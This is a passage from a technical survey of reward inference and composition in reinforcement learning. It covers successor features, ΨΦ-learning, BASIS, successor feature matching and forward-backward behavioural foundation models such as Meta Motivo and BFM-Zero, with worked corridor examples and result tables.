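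The agent's own experience also improved its model of the other agents. In a simulated roundabout, the researchers withheld a fifth of the other drivers' recordings and measured how often each method predicted the withheld actions. Behavioural cloning and ITD alone each reached a little over 80 per cent. When the agent also practised a series of tasks itself, ITD's accuracy rose to about 95 per cent, because the agent's rewards corrected the φ it used to model the other drivers. Behavioural cloning has no equivalent of φ, so the agent's rewards cannot improve it.

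### What the bound allows

Barreto and colleagues bounded GPI's loss by the distance between the new task and the nearest known one. Filos and colleagues add the errors that come from learning φ and ψ:

Q*(s, a) − Q_π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · [φ_max · minⱼ ‖w′ − wⱼ‖ + 2δ_r + ‖w′‖δ_ψ + δ_r/(1 − γ)].

Here w′ is the new task's weight vector and the wⱼ are the demonstrators'. δ_r is the largest error on any one step when φ · w approximates a true reward, and δ_ψ is the error in the successor features. The term 2δ_r counts the reward error twice, once for the nearest demonstrator's task and once for the new task. The last term is the reward error accumulated over a policy's whole lifetime. Filos, Lyle and colleagues label the distance term "relevance of demonstrations" and the others "approximation error" in *ΨΦ-Learning*, the slides for their conference talk.

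Small errors grow quickly in this formula because it multiplies the reward error by 1/(1 − γ) twice. Suppose γ = 0.9, ψ is exact, the rewards are off by 0.01 per step, and the new task is identical to a demonstrated one. The bound on the loss is still 20 × (0.02 + 0.1) = 2.4. In the corridor, with coins worth 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2, so the bound gives no information. In FruitBot, a video game with obstacles and fruit, the researchers used γ = 0.999, and the same errors would give a bound of about 20,000. On the highway they used γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite.

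The theorem also assumes that every demonstrator behaves optimally, while ITD assumes only soft-optimal behaviour. The theorem shows which errors matter, but the case for the method depends on the experiments.

### Recovered rewards against copied policies

In one experiment, the researchers trained a new agent on the reward ITD had inferred from demonstrations, then measured the agent's performance on the true reward to see how good the inferred one was. They scaled the scores so that 1.0 was the performance of the same kind of agent trained on the true reward.

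They compared ITD with behavioural cloning and two other imitation methods. *Soft Q imitation learning* (SQIL) trains a policy by reinforcement learning, giving a fixed reward for steps from the demonstrations and zero reward for the learner's own steps. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's and uses its output as a reward.

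| Method | Infers an explicit reward | Roundabout | CoinGrid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | no | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| SQIL | no | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| GAIL | yes | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| ITD | yes | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

ITD clearly outperformed the other methods in the roundabout. In CoinGrid, its lead over GAIL was about the size of the uncertainty over three runs, though its lead over cloning was larger. In FruitBot, cloning scored slightly higher than ITD, SQIL tied with ITD, and every method reached only about a third of what an agent could achieve with the true reward. FruitBot is the only one of the three environments in which the agent sees raw images, so inferring a reward gave no advantage in the environment where inference was hardest.

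Some of ITD's advantage over cloning may also come from practice in the environment. The researchers trained an agent there on the inferred reward, whereas the cloned policy learned only from the recordings.

All these tests involve reproducing demonstrated behaviour, and they show that a reward can work about as well as a policy for this, and sometimes better. Filos and colleagues used CoinGrid to test whether a reward is better than a policy for tasks that were not demonstrated.

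### The red and green mixtures

The learner received demonstrations from agents that collected only red coins or only green coins, and then faced the four red and green mixtures. The researchers measured its performance after zero, one, and 100 episodes of training on the new task.

| Method and extra episodes | Collect both | Red, avoid green | Green, avoid red | Avoid both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
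| SQIL, 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| ΨΦ-learning, 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| SQIL, 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| ΨΦ-learning, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SQIL, 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ΨΦ-learning, 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The best possible score appears to be 1.0 on every task, including the one where the agent should collect neither colour.

The zero-shot scores are weak. ΨΦ-learning did better than SQIL on the three tasks that involved avoidance, but it was far from the best score on each, and the uncertainties were large (0.2 ± 0.1 for each mixed task and −0.4 ± 0.2 for avoiding both). After one episode, it reached the maximum score on every task.

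Much of this jump probably comes from the agent discovering what the task was. It was not given the new weights, so it had to estimate them from the rewards it received, and it could not detect the new penalty on green coins until it had touched one. In CoinGrid, φ has only four entries, so a regression on one episode's rewards can determine the weights. The first-episode scores therefore reflect both the reward lost while discovering the task and any errors in ψ. Supplying the weights from the start would have separated these effects, but someone would have had to translate "avoid green" into the learned features. This is easy in CoinGrid, where we can see which feature responds to which colour, and much harder in FruitBot, which has 64 features learned from images.

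SQIL's scores look like those of an agent that picks up every coin it can reach. That behavior is right for the first task, wrong half the time for the mixed tasks and completely wrong for the last. SQIL needed up to 100 episodes to unlearn it, even though the researchers trained a separate SQIL model for each of the four tasks and a single ΨΦ-learning model for all of them.

This makes SQIL a poor stand-in for a method that combines policies, because it has no separate policies to choose among or merge. A fairer baseline would clone the red and green demonstrators separately and then combine the clones. For "red, avoid green", for example, it could divide the red clone's action probabilities by the green clone's. At a temperature of 0.1, the red clone in the corridor goes left from the start with probability 0.85 and the green clone with probability 0.18. Dividing the probabilities for each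 direction makes left about 26 times as likely as right. This agent collects the red coin and avoids the green one without inferring a reward.

The clones would still have to learn that green had become bad, and the reward-based method has an advantage in learning this. When a reward-based agent steps on a green coin and loses a point, it can tell from φ which feature was present on that step, so it knows which weight to change. An agent that mixes clones has no features to attach the penalty to. It can try different mixtures and compare their scores, but this is likely to take more than one episode. The CoinGrid results are good evidence that learned features help an agent identify a new task quickly, but much weaker evidence that copied policies cannot be combined to solve it, because none of the baselines combined them.

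The agent now has a shared φ, a ψ and a w for each demonstrator, and its own policy, which it can use for GPI on any new weights. The number of ψs to learn grows with the number of demonstrators, so Filos and colleagues suggest replacing the separate copies with a single network that takes the weights as an input.

### Learning the features before seeing demonstrations

Filos and colleagues use demonstrations to infer both which features matter and how much each demonstrator cares about them. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) separates these two steps. Its method, BASIS, first learns the features by ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks with known rewards, then uses demonstrations to infer how much the demonstrator cares about each feature. The paper compares this with how people guess each other's goals quickly because they already have a good idea of what someone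 might reasonably want. For example, a person walking towards a wall is more likely to want the light switch than a random point on the wall.

In the first stage, the agent practises several tasks in one environment. It learns φ and a w for each task by fitting φ · w to the rewards it observes. It then learns ψ from φ in the usual forward direction, without changing φ. This avoids the instability that Barreto and colleagues encountered when they learned φ and ψ at the same time.

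In the second stage, the agent sees demonstrations of a new task, without rewards. It starts with its existing φ and ψ and sets the new w to the average of the weights it learned during practice, so as not to favour any particular goal. It then adjusts w and ψ to minimise the same cloning loss as ITD, while keeping ψ consistent with φ. Because φ doesn't change at this stage, the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features the agent has already learned.

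BASIS trains one ψ for all the practice tasks, but this ψ cannot be exact for all of them because their best policies differ. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit the new task either, so the second stage keeps correcting it.

The main test used a grid world with red, orange and green fruit. In each practice task, the agent learned to pick one type of fruit. The demonstrator then showed a mixture the agent had not seen, choosing red fruit 80 per cent of the time, orange 20 per cent and green never. In the other two environments, a highway and a roundabout, the demonstrator's task combined target speed, following distance and lane in a way that the practice tasks had not.

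The experiments compared BASIS with three methods. IQ-Learn is an imitation method that also yields a reward, and IQL (inverse Q-learning) infers a reward from the demonstrator's action values. The third had the same network and losses as BASIS but learned its practice tasks from demonstrations. BASIS came closer to the demonstrator's return than all three in every environment, using less than a third of the demonstrations that the best of them needed. In the fruit world, BASIS predicted the reward more accurately after 100 demonstrations than the others did after 1,000. On the highway, where the demonstrator preferred the left lane, the BASIS agent kept to it about 80 per cent of the time and the IQ-Learn agent 60 per cent, while the others showed no clear preference.

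The number of demonstrations doesn't include BASIS's pretraining. IQ-Learn and IQL had no pretraining, so comparing BASIS with them partly measures the value of prior experience. The baseline pretrained on demonstrations is a fairer comparison, but it never reached the maximum reward on its pretraining tasks, so it started the test at a disadvantage.

BASIS also predicted rewards better than it acted on them. In the fruit world, the demonstrator earned a total of 40. After 10,000 demonstrations, the BASIS agent still fell 15 short, which implies a return of about 25, or a little over 60 per cent of the demonstrator's total. This suggests that, at least here, the hard part was turning a good estimate of the reward into a good policy. The shortfall is also consistent with the weakness of a single ψ.

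Abdulhai and colleagues tested the method without practice tasks and, separately, without successor features. Without practice tasks, it matched or beat all three baselines in the fruit world and on the highway, but did badly in the roundabout, the most complex of the three environments. With practice tasks but without successor features, it beat two of the baselines in the roundabout. Practice therefore seems to matter most in complex environments. The researchers say the method's main limitation is that someone has to design practice tasks relevant to what the demonstrators will want. If all the practice tasks had concerned red and orange fruit, φ might lack the features needed to represent a preference for green fruit.

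In BASIS, the demonstrator shows the mixture directly, so the experiment tests whether known features can describe a new preference, not whether an agent can combine two demonstrated preferences. But since φ stays fixed, the weights that BASIS infers from different demonstrators all refer to the same features, so an agent could add them to get a meaningful reward. It would still need policies for that reward, and BASIS doesn't keep the separate policy library that GPI would need.

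*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) also splits the reward into parts, but does so to help a robot do one task in many scenes. It infers the parts from a few demonstrations. One part is a proximity function, which measures how far a state is from expert behaviour and guides the agent back while it explores. On navigation and robot manipulation tasks with varied object positions, table layouts and starting poses, the method succeeded 81.2 per cent of the time on average and beat the strongest baseline for each task by an average of 24.7 percentage points. Reweighting the proximity function would not be a useful way to describe a different goal, so it is a component of the training signal more than of the demonstrator's preferences.

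### Matching a demonstrator without naming a reward

Many IRL methods alternate between an adversarial search for a reward under which the demonstrator does better than the learner and training the learner on that reward. This process is slow and often unstable. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer et al., 2024) replaces the adversarial search with a formula.

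Let ψ̂_E be the demonstrator's successor features, averaged over starting states, and ψ̂_π the learner's. If the reward is φ · w, the demonstrator outperforms the learner by

(ψ̂_E − ψ̂_π) · w.

Among all vectors w of a given length, the inner product w · (ψ̂_E − ψ̂_π) is largest when w points in the same direction as the gap ψ̂_E − ψ̂_π. The adversary can therefore use the gap itself as w, without a search. The learner trains on that reward, recalculates the gap and repeats.

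If the corridor demonstrator goes left for the red coin and the learner currently goes right for the green one, the demonstrator's successor features from the start are (0.9, 0), the learner's are (0, 0.81), and the gap is (0.9, −0.81). The training reward is therefore positive for red coins and negative for green ones, although the demonstrator never showed any dislike of green. Once the learner also goes left, the gap is (0, 0) and the reward is zero. The weights at each stage describe how the learner differs from the demonstrator at that stage, so they are useful for training but are not an estimate of what the demonstrator wanted.

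The method still works without identifying the correct reward, because a learner with the same successor features as the demonstrator earns the same total reward from the starting state under every reward function that φ can express.

To calculate ψ̂_E, the learner simply adds up discounted features along the recordings. If φ depends only on the state, it doesn't need the demonstrator's actions at all, which opens the way to learning from video or motion capture. It learns its own ψ from its own experience. It can estimate the average ψ̂_π from any of its stored steps, using the identity

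ψ̂_π = E[ψ(s, a) − γψ(s′, a′)] / (1 − γ),

where a and a′ are actions that its current policy would choose. It then changes its policy in the direction that most increases ψ · w.

Jain and colleagues also learn φ during training. They tried six kinds of features, including fixed random features, features from which a network can reconstruct the state, and features trained adversarially to distinguish the learner from the demonstrator. Features that help predict the next state from the current state and action worked best. These are not specific to any task, but they may not be able to express the demonstrator's reward, so a learner could match them perfectly and still miss something the demonstrator cared about.

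The experiments used ten control tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, with simulated bodies such as a walker and a quadruped. The method was given one demonstration of each task, without actions, and then trained for a million steps. Its average score, scaled between a random policy and the demonstrator, was 16 per cent higher than its competitors', although two of them, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, were given the demonstrator's actions. With a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, the method's performance hardly changed, while the adversarial methods did considerably worse.

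An agent trained this way keeps φ, the ψ of its own policy and the demonstrator's totals ψ̂_E. Multiplying ψ̂_E by new weights estimates what the demonstrator's behaviour would earn on a new task, and the agent's ψ could join a GPI library. But the training weights shrink to zero as the imitation succeeds, so the method leaves no w for a red demonstrator that could be added to the w for a green one.

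Combining the totals directly works poorly. Averaging the totals of the two corridor demonstrators gives (0.45, 0.405). A learner that matched this average would go for the red coin in half of its episodes and the green coin in the other half. If the coins were worth the same, it would earn 0.855 on average, while always going for red earns 0.9. Subtracting the totals to get "red, avoid green" gives (0.9, −0.81), which no agent can match because nobody can collect a negative number of coins. The agent would have to treat those numbers as weights, which means combining rewards again.

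Separate runs also learn separate features, so the first entry of one agent's ψ may not mean the same thing as the first entry of another's. Building a library from these agents would require using the same fixed φ in every run. Jain and colleagues suggest using pretrained features to speed up learning on harder tasks, and these would also provide a shared φ.

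## One pretrained model for every reward

Filos and colleagues learned their features from one set of demonstrators and kept separate successor features for each of them. Other researchers train features and policies in an environment before anyone has specified a task. The result, a *behavioural foundation model*, is a single policy network whose behaviour depends on an extra input vector z. The user calculates z from a reward or a demonstration and runs the policy without further training. One of the main training methods uses *forward-backward representations*, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021.

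### Predicting every future state

Successor features predict the totals of a chosen list of quantities. The *successor measure* predicts visits to every state, with later visits discounted. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, define it for a policy π and any set of states X as

M_π(X | s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ₊₁ is in X | s, a, π).

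In a world with few states, this is a table much like Dayan's successor representation. These are the rows for the start of the corridor, with one column for each cell the agent may enter.

| First step, then policy | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then "go left" | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, then "go right" | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Right, then "go left" | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
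| Right, then "go right" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The two outer columns are the successor features for the red and green coins. The inner columns let the agent evaluate rewards that have nothing to do with coins. As before, the value is the total of predicted visits times rewards:

Q_π(s, a) = Σ M_π(s′ | s, a) · r(s′), summed over all states s′.

If every step adds a reward of −0.01, which the coin features could not represent, going left for a red coin worth 1 has a value of 0.9 − 0.01 × 1.9 = 0.881.

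### Forward and backward vectors

A robot whose state consists of hundreds of continuous measurements has no such table. The forward-backward method approximates it with two networks, F and B, that each output a vector of d numbers:

M_π(s′ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a) · B(s′) · ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that lies at s′. The *forward* vector F summarises where the agent is heading, and the *backward* vector B describes a state as a place to arrive at. Putting this product into the formula for Q gives

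Q_π(s, a) ≈ Σ F(s, a) · B(s′) · ρ(s′) · r(s′) = F(s, a) · E[r(s′)B(s′)].

F does not depend on s′, so it comes out of the sum. What remains is an average of B over the training states, with each state weighted by its reward. This average is the task vector,

z = E[r(s)B(s)].

Suppose the training data cover the six corridor cells equally, so ρ is 1/6 everywhere. With d = 6, B can map each cell to a vector with a 6 in that cell's entry and zeros elsewhere. F then holds a row of the table above, and z is the list of the six rewards. With d = 2, B might keep only the entries for the two coin cells. F then holds the successor features for the coins, and z holds the preference weights w. The red task becomes (1, 0), as before, but a reward for entering cell +1 becomes (0, 0), the same as no reward.

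So far F describes one policy. To cover many, the method makes z an input to F and defines a policy for each z:

π_z(s) = the action a with the largest F(s, a, z) · z.

The definition is circular because F(s, a, z) predicts where π_z leads, and π_z depends on that prediction. Training adjusts both until they agree, without using any rewards. Each training step draws a random z, a recorded transition from s to s′, and an unrelated state s⁺. It then moves the predicted visits to s⁺ towards the value that the Bellman equation requires, which is one visit if s′ is s⁺, plus γ times the visits to s⁺ predicted from s′.

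*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) restates Touati and Ollivier's central theorem. If the factorisation and the definition of π_z both hold exactly for every z, then π_z is optimal for any bounded reward whose task vector is z. This is because F(s, a, z) · z is then the true Q function of π_z under that reward. Since π_z takes the action with the highest Q in every state, no other policy can do better.

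### Adding rewards adds vectors

The average that produces z is linear in the reward. For two rewards with task vectors z₁ and z₂,

E[(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)B] = w₁E[r₁B] + w₂E[r₂B] = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂.

A user who has vectors for walking and for raising an arm can therefore get the vector for any weighted mixture of them by arithmetic, even with negative weights.

Adding the task vectors avoids the overestimate that came from adding Q functions in the corridor, because the forward-backward model calculates F(s, a, z₁ + z₂) · (z₁ + z₂), the value of one policy pursuing the whole mixture. That policy's behaviour can change completely from one weighting to the next.

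The model also doesn't need a library of old policies. With generalised policy improvement, the agent didn't know how to collect coins because both demonstrators had avoided them. A forward-backward model could still collect them if its training data included visits to the coins and training produced a good policy for the z that represents this task.

Tirinzoni and colleagues point out that rescaling z is safe, since multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. But rescaling the parts of a mixture separately can change their relative weights. If a red coin gives a reward of 1 and a green coin gives 0.1, rescaling both vectors to the same length before adding them makes the coins count equally. Rescaling preserves the weights only if it comes after the addition.

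### What a demonstration becomes

To encode a demonstration with states s₁, …, sₙ, Tirinzoni and colleagues average their backward vectors:

z = (B(s₁) + … + B(sₙ)) / n.

Averaging B over a demonstration is the reward formula in another form. Suppose the reward for each state is its share of the demonstration divided by ρ(s), its share of the training data. Weighting B by this reward and averaging over the training data cancels ρ and leaves the average of B over the demonstration. So the model treats a demonstration as a reward for visiting the states the demonstrator visited, with more reward for states that are rare in the training data.

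That can misrepresent what the demonstrator wanted. The red demonstrator passes through cells 0, −1 and −2, each of which makes up a third of the recording and a sixth of the training data. With d = 6, the agent therefore gets a reward of 2 for entering any of the three. Walking to the coin earns 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 and ends the episode, while pacing between cells 0 and −1 earns 2 on every step, or 20 in total, so the best policy for this reward never takes the coin. With the two coin features, the same recording becomes (2, 0), which is the red task at twice the scale, and the agent behaves correctly. Filos and colleagues' inverse method put the reward on the coin by subtracting successive predictions. The method here does so only if the features ignore the cells along the way.

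Combining demonstrations is easy to analyse. If two recordings both contain n states and have vectors z₁ and z₂, the vector for all 2n states together is

(nz₁ + nz₂) / 2n = (z₁ + z₂) / 2.

Averaging the vectors thus gives the same result as pooling the recordings when their lengths are equal, but not when they differ. With the coin features, the red recording has three states and becomes (2, 0), while the green one has four and becomes (0, 1.5). Their average is (1, 0.75), but the pooled recording gives (0.86, 0.86). An agent in cell +1 would go back for the red coin under the average, but take the nearby green one under the pooled vector. Weighting each vector by its recording's length makes the two results match.

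The average is a weighted mixture, with each recording contributing a reward for the places it visited. An agent can score well by visiting only one demonstrator's places, so the average does not express "and". It does not express a sequence either, because it ignores order, so a recording of red then green has the same vector as one with the same states in reverse. The agent also usually won't divide its time as the demonstrators did. When Jain and colleagues' learner matches the average of two demonstrators' feature totals, it goes for each coin half the time. A forward-backward model instead uses the average as a reward, and its policy for that reward takes whichever coin is worth more from the agent's position.

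The same z therefore describes a reward, φ · z for suitable features φ, and selects a policy, π_z. A user who averages the z vectors of two demonstrations can describe the same calculation as adding two inferred rewards or as blending two imitation policies. Within such a model, it makes little sense to ask whether rewards or policies combine better. It is more useful to ask how the user computed z from each demonstration.

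### Several kinds of imitation in one model

Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, used pretrained models of this kind to imitate an expert almost instantly from a few demonstrations, without reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. The workshop version of *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* lists the principles that one model can accommodate, which include behavioural cloning, feature matching, and methods that turn the demonstration into a reward or a goal. In its experiments, this kind of imitation matched and often surpassed the best methods that learn from fixed data. (*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) takes up imitation with these models when the environment has changed.)

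The principles choose from the same set of policies in different ways. Cloning searches for the z whose policy makes the recorded actions most probable. Feature matching, a form of distribution matching, searches for the z whose policy visits states similar to the demonstrator's. The reward-based method calculates z by averaging B, with no search. Tirinzoni and colleagues, who include four of the same authors, chose this method for their model, calling it "simple yet empirically effective".

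For imitation alone, the choice may matter little. In the corridor, the red demonstrator goes left from cell 0, and so does π_z for any z that puts a positive weight on red and at most 1.11 times that weight on green. Cloning and feature matching cannot distinguish these vectors, because all of them lead to the red coin. The reward-based method returns (2, 0), which gives green zero weight.

This matters a great deal when combining tasks. Suppose cloning produces (1, 1) for the red demonstrator and (0.5, 1) for the green one, both of which reproduce the recordings perfectly. A user who wants red without green subtracts the second from the first and gets (0.5, 0), which has no penalty for touching green. The averages of B give (2, 0) − (0, 1.5) = (2, −1.5), which does penalize touching green. An experiment that measures only how well the model imitates cannot detect this difference.

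The average also loses timing, which matters when a robot has to reproduce a dance. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adopts a solution from Pirotta and colleagues. It uses a sequence of vectors, each covering only the next few states of the recording, and switches to a new one at every step.

### Meta Motivo, a simulated humanoid

Tirinzoni and colleagues trained Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body with 23 moving parts. Forward-backward training alone gives little guidance on which policies to favour, and random movement seldom produces anything as useful as walking, so they added 8,902 motion-capture recordings (about 29 hours) of body positions without actions. The model encodes each recording as a z by averaging B. A discriminator, which is a classifier like the one in GAIL, then gives π_z extra reward for visiting states that look as if they came from the recording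 with that z.

The researchers then tested Meta Motivo zero-shot on 45 rewards, 50 target poses and 990 recordings that it had not seen, and compared it with specialist agents trained separately for each task. Averaged over tasks, Meta Motivo achieved 61 per cent of the specialist's score on the rewards and 48 per cent of its success rate on the poses. It followed 83 per cent of the new recordings, compared with 94 per cent for the best specialist. A network more than ten times larger raised the first two figures to 72 and 67 per cent. Finding a policy for a new reward and running it for 300 steps took about 12 seconds. A planning method with access to the true simulator scored about 18 per cent more but needed at least half an hour.

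The specialists scored higher but did not always behave better. Fifty human evaluators found that the two kinds of agent completed the reward tasks about equally often, but judged Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83 per cent of cases and the specialists' in 4 per cent. A reward such as "move forward at this speed" does not penalise flailing arms, but Meta Motivo learned how people move from the recordings.

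The discriminator pulls π_z towards recorded movement, so π_z is not purely the best policy for the reward z. To find out what the reward-maximising part contributes, the researchers removed F · z from the policy's training, which left something close to plain imitation conditioned on z. Performance fell on both rewards and tracking, so evaluating future rewards helped even when the task was to copy a motion.

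The model also struggles with movements unlike those in its recordings, such as movements on the ground, and it cannot handle objects or navigate, because its state describes only its own body. Even a combination of two recorded movements may be unlike anything in training. Training draws some z vectors from recordings, some from single target states and some at random, but in a space of hundreds of dimensions a random draw almost never falls near the average of the vectors for two particular recordings. Good behaviour near that average therefore depends on how well the networks generalise.

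### Combined rewards on a real robot

Li and colleagues extended the method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. They trained BFM-Zero in simulation, using 40 recordings of several minutes each. To prepare it for real hardware, they varied masses, friction and sensor noise during training and penalised movements that might damage the robot. The policy received only what the robot's sensors could measure, along with its recent history.

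The table shows the scores in simulation. Lower is better for tracking and poses, and higher is better for rewards, where each of the 500 steps adds at most 1 to the score.

| Model and test | Tracking error | Reward score | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information, no variation in physics | 1.07 | 299 | 1.03 |
| Robot's sensors, varied physics | 1.10 | 222 | 1.14 |
| Same model, different simulator | 1.08 | 207 | 1.10 |

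Making the model suitable for a real robot barely affected tracking but lowered the reward score by a quarter. Li and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the rewards, which were sparse and so magnified small mistakes. They also suspect that the varied physics made it harder to infer z. When they inferred z again for the same reward from different samples of states, they got different policies, and a few of the policies for standing still did very badly.

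They measured only tracking on the robot. The average error over six motions was 1.14, compared with 0.80 in simulation with varied physics. They calculate the gap as 0.0117 radians per joint and consider it acceptable, though it is an increase of about 40 per cent. For rewards and poses, they show demonstrations on the robot but report no scores.

BFM-Zero also directly tests adding rewards. Eight of the 24 rewards in simulation combined walking or turning with arm movements, but the paper does not report a separate average for them. On the robot, the researchers added a reward for raising the arms to rewards for walking backwards and sideways, and photographs show the robot doing both at once. This is good evidence that linear combination can work on hardware, though the case is favourable because the robot can pursue arm and leg goals at the same time. The paper does not compare the result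 with a policy trained for the combined reward, so we don't know how much performance was lost by combining rewards.

Li and colleagues also blended two behaviours by taking the point halfway along the arc between their z vectors, and the robot produced sensible intermediate movements. The halfway point between two vectors of equal length is their rescaled sum, so the blend is also the policy for the equally weighted sum of the two rewards.

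### When the features miss part of the reward

The corridor model with two coin features could not represent a reward for entering cell +1. Every model with a finite d has this problem to some degree. Li and colleagues note that F holds the successor features of

φ(s) = (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹ B(s),

so the reward that the model actually pursues is φ(s) · z. Among all vectors, z = E[rB] is the one for which φ · z best fits r, measured by the average squared error over the training states. (The usual formula for that fit is (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹E[φr], and substituting φ turns it into E[rB].) Whatever part of the reward this fit leaves out is the *reward projection error*. Meta Motivo has an obvious one, since B depends only on the state and so cannot represent the penalties for violent actions that many of the test rewards contain. The discriminator has to discourage such actions instead.

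Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, argue that average squared error is the wrong target. If one state in a thousand pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, a fit that predicts zero everywhere has an average squared error of only 0.001, yet it omits the task entirely. They prove that the loss from pursuing an approximate reward r̂ in place of r is at most

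‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖_∞,

where Δr is the difference between the rewards and ΔM is the difference between the successor measures of the two optimal policies. The visits of any policy sum to 1/(1 − γ), so ‖ΔM‖₁ cannot exceed 2/(1 − γ). In the worst case, this gives back the projection term in the bound that Barreto, Borsa and colleagues proved for successor features. The new bound is smaller when the two policies visit similar states, and it falls to zero if they visit the same ones, however badly the rewards fit.

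An agent can't calculate ΔM without already knowing the best policy, so the BLS method uses a substitute. It divides the states into high-reward and low-reward groups, then adjusts z to widen the gap between their predicted rewards. A penalty keeps the predictions close to those of the least-squares fit. The adjustment takes about a second.

On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, BLS raised the average success rate of a forward-backward model from 40.8 to 44.8 per cent. The gain was much larger with some other kinds of features. In one maze task, the researchers varied the number of features in HILP, another feature-learning method, and measured these success rates in per cent.

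| Number of features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 70.9 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 22.0 |
| BLS | 84.7 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

Adding features made least squares far less reliable here, even though it should reduce the projection error. BLS used the same networks and still succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, so they contained a good policy that least squares had failed to find. Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in BFM-Zero. Its reward score rose from 214 with 32 dimensions to 307 with 512, then fell to 252 with 1,024, although tracking kept improving. When they searched for a better z on some of the tasks where the largest model did badly, that model matched or beat the smaller ones.

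BLS infers task vectors better than least squares but makes them harder to compose, a problem Tu and colleagues do not discuss. Least squares is linear in the reward, so adding the vectors of two tasks gives the vector for their summed reward. This does not hold for BLS because it is not linear. When rewards vary smoothly, BLS takes the top 5 per cent of states as its high-reward group, and a state that is fairly good for both tasks may be in the top 5 per cent for the mixture but for neither task alone. Someone using BLS therefore has to add the reward functions first and then infer a new z, which is impossible if only the task vectors remain.

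*Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) corrects the projection error through practice on the new task, so it is not zero-shot. Tu and colleagues gave its two methods 20 practice episodes per task, and the methods averaged 20.8 and 27.7 per cent success over five kinds of features. Without practice, least squares averaged 28.7 per cent and BLS 35.1 per cent.

The comparison also bears on whether forward-backward training is worth its complexity. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models (2026)* argues in its title for a simpler alternative. In Tu and colleagues' tests with least squares, features that TD-JEPA learned by predicting future states scored 32.6 per cent, compared with 40.8 for the forward-backward model. With BLS, TD-JEPA's features scored 45.3 and the forward-backward model's scored 44.8. Much of the apparent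 advantage of forward-backward features therefore came from how well they suited least squares.

### When the policies are missing

Even a perfect z doesn't help if the model has no suitable policy for it. Tirinzoni and colleagues warn that forward-backward models tend to collapse to a few policies when d is finite and the data cover the environment poorly. The task vectors would still add correctly, but many different sums would produce the same behaviour.

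*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) reports that the original method had worked only on toy problems and fairly simple locomotion, with data from undirected exploration. On some benchmarks, its improved version matched agents trained on a single task with full access to the rewards. But large, varied data may not be enough. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a forward-backward model on all 30 million steps that Meta Motivo had collected during training, without letting the model act in the environment. It performed substantially worse than Meta Motivo.

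The choice of data also matters when the user calculates z, because z is an average over a set of states. Li and colleagues compared human recordings with the robot's own simulated experience. The recordings gave better policies for walking in various directions, while the robot's experience worked better for turning on the spot, crouching and walking low. A user who wants the robot to crouch while walking backwards has to choose one set of states for both parts or combine two estimates of different quality.

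### Mixtures that no sum of rewards can express

Some tasks are not sums of rewards. Bagatella and colleagues give the example of an agent with one state and two actions that should try both equally often. If the actions have different rewards, the best policy always takes the better one. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, so nothing makes the model choose the even split. The same problem arises for an agent that should go for red and green half the time each, as the pooled corridor demonstrators did.

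Bagatella and colleagues' *soft* forward-backward model adds a bonus for randomness to every policy's objective. The direction of z still specifies the reward, while its length determines how random the policy is. At length zero the policy picks actions uniformly, and as the length approaches 1 it becomes nearly deterministic. They prove that, with exact training, this family contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best one for any differentiable objective that depends on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action.

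The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists but does not identify which z selects it. In a small test environment, the researchers drew 1,024 random vectors z, estimated each policy's score with a separate generative model of its future states, and ran the policy with the highest estimate. They tested both the ordinary and the soft model this way on seven objectives.

| Objective | Ordinary | Soft |
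|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reaching a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imitating a deterministic agent | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Imitating a random agent | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Exploring evenly | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Reward under a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Robust reward | 0.79 | 0.96 |

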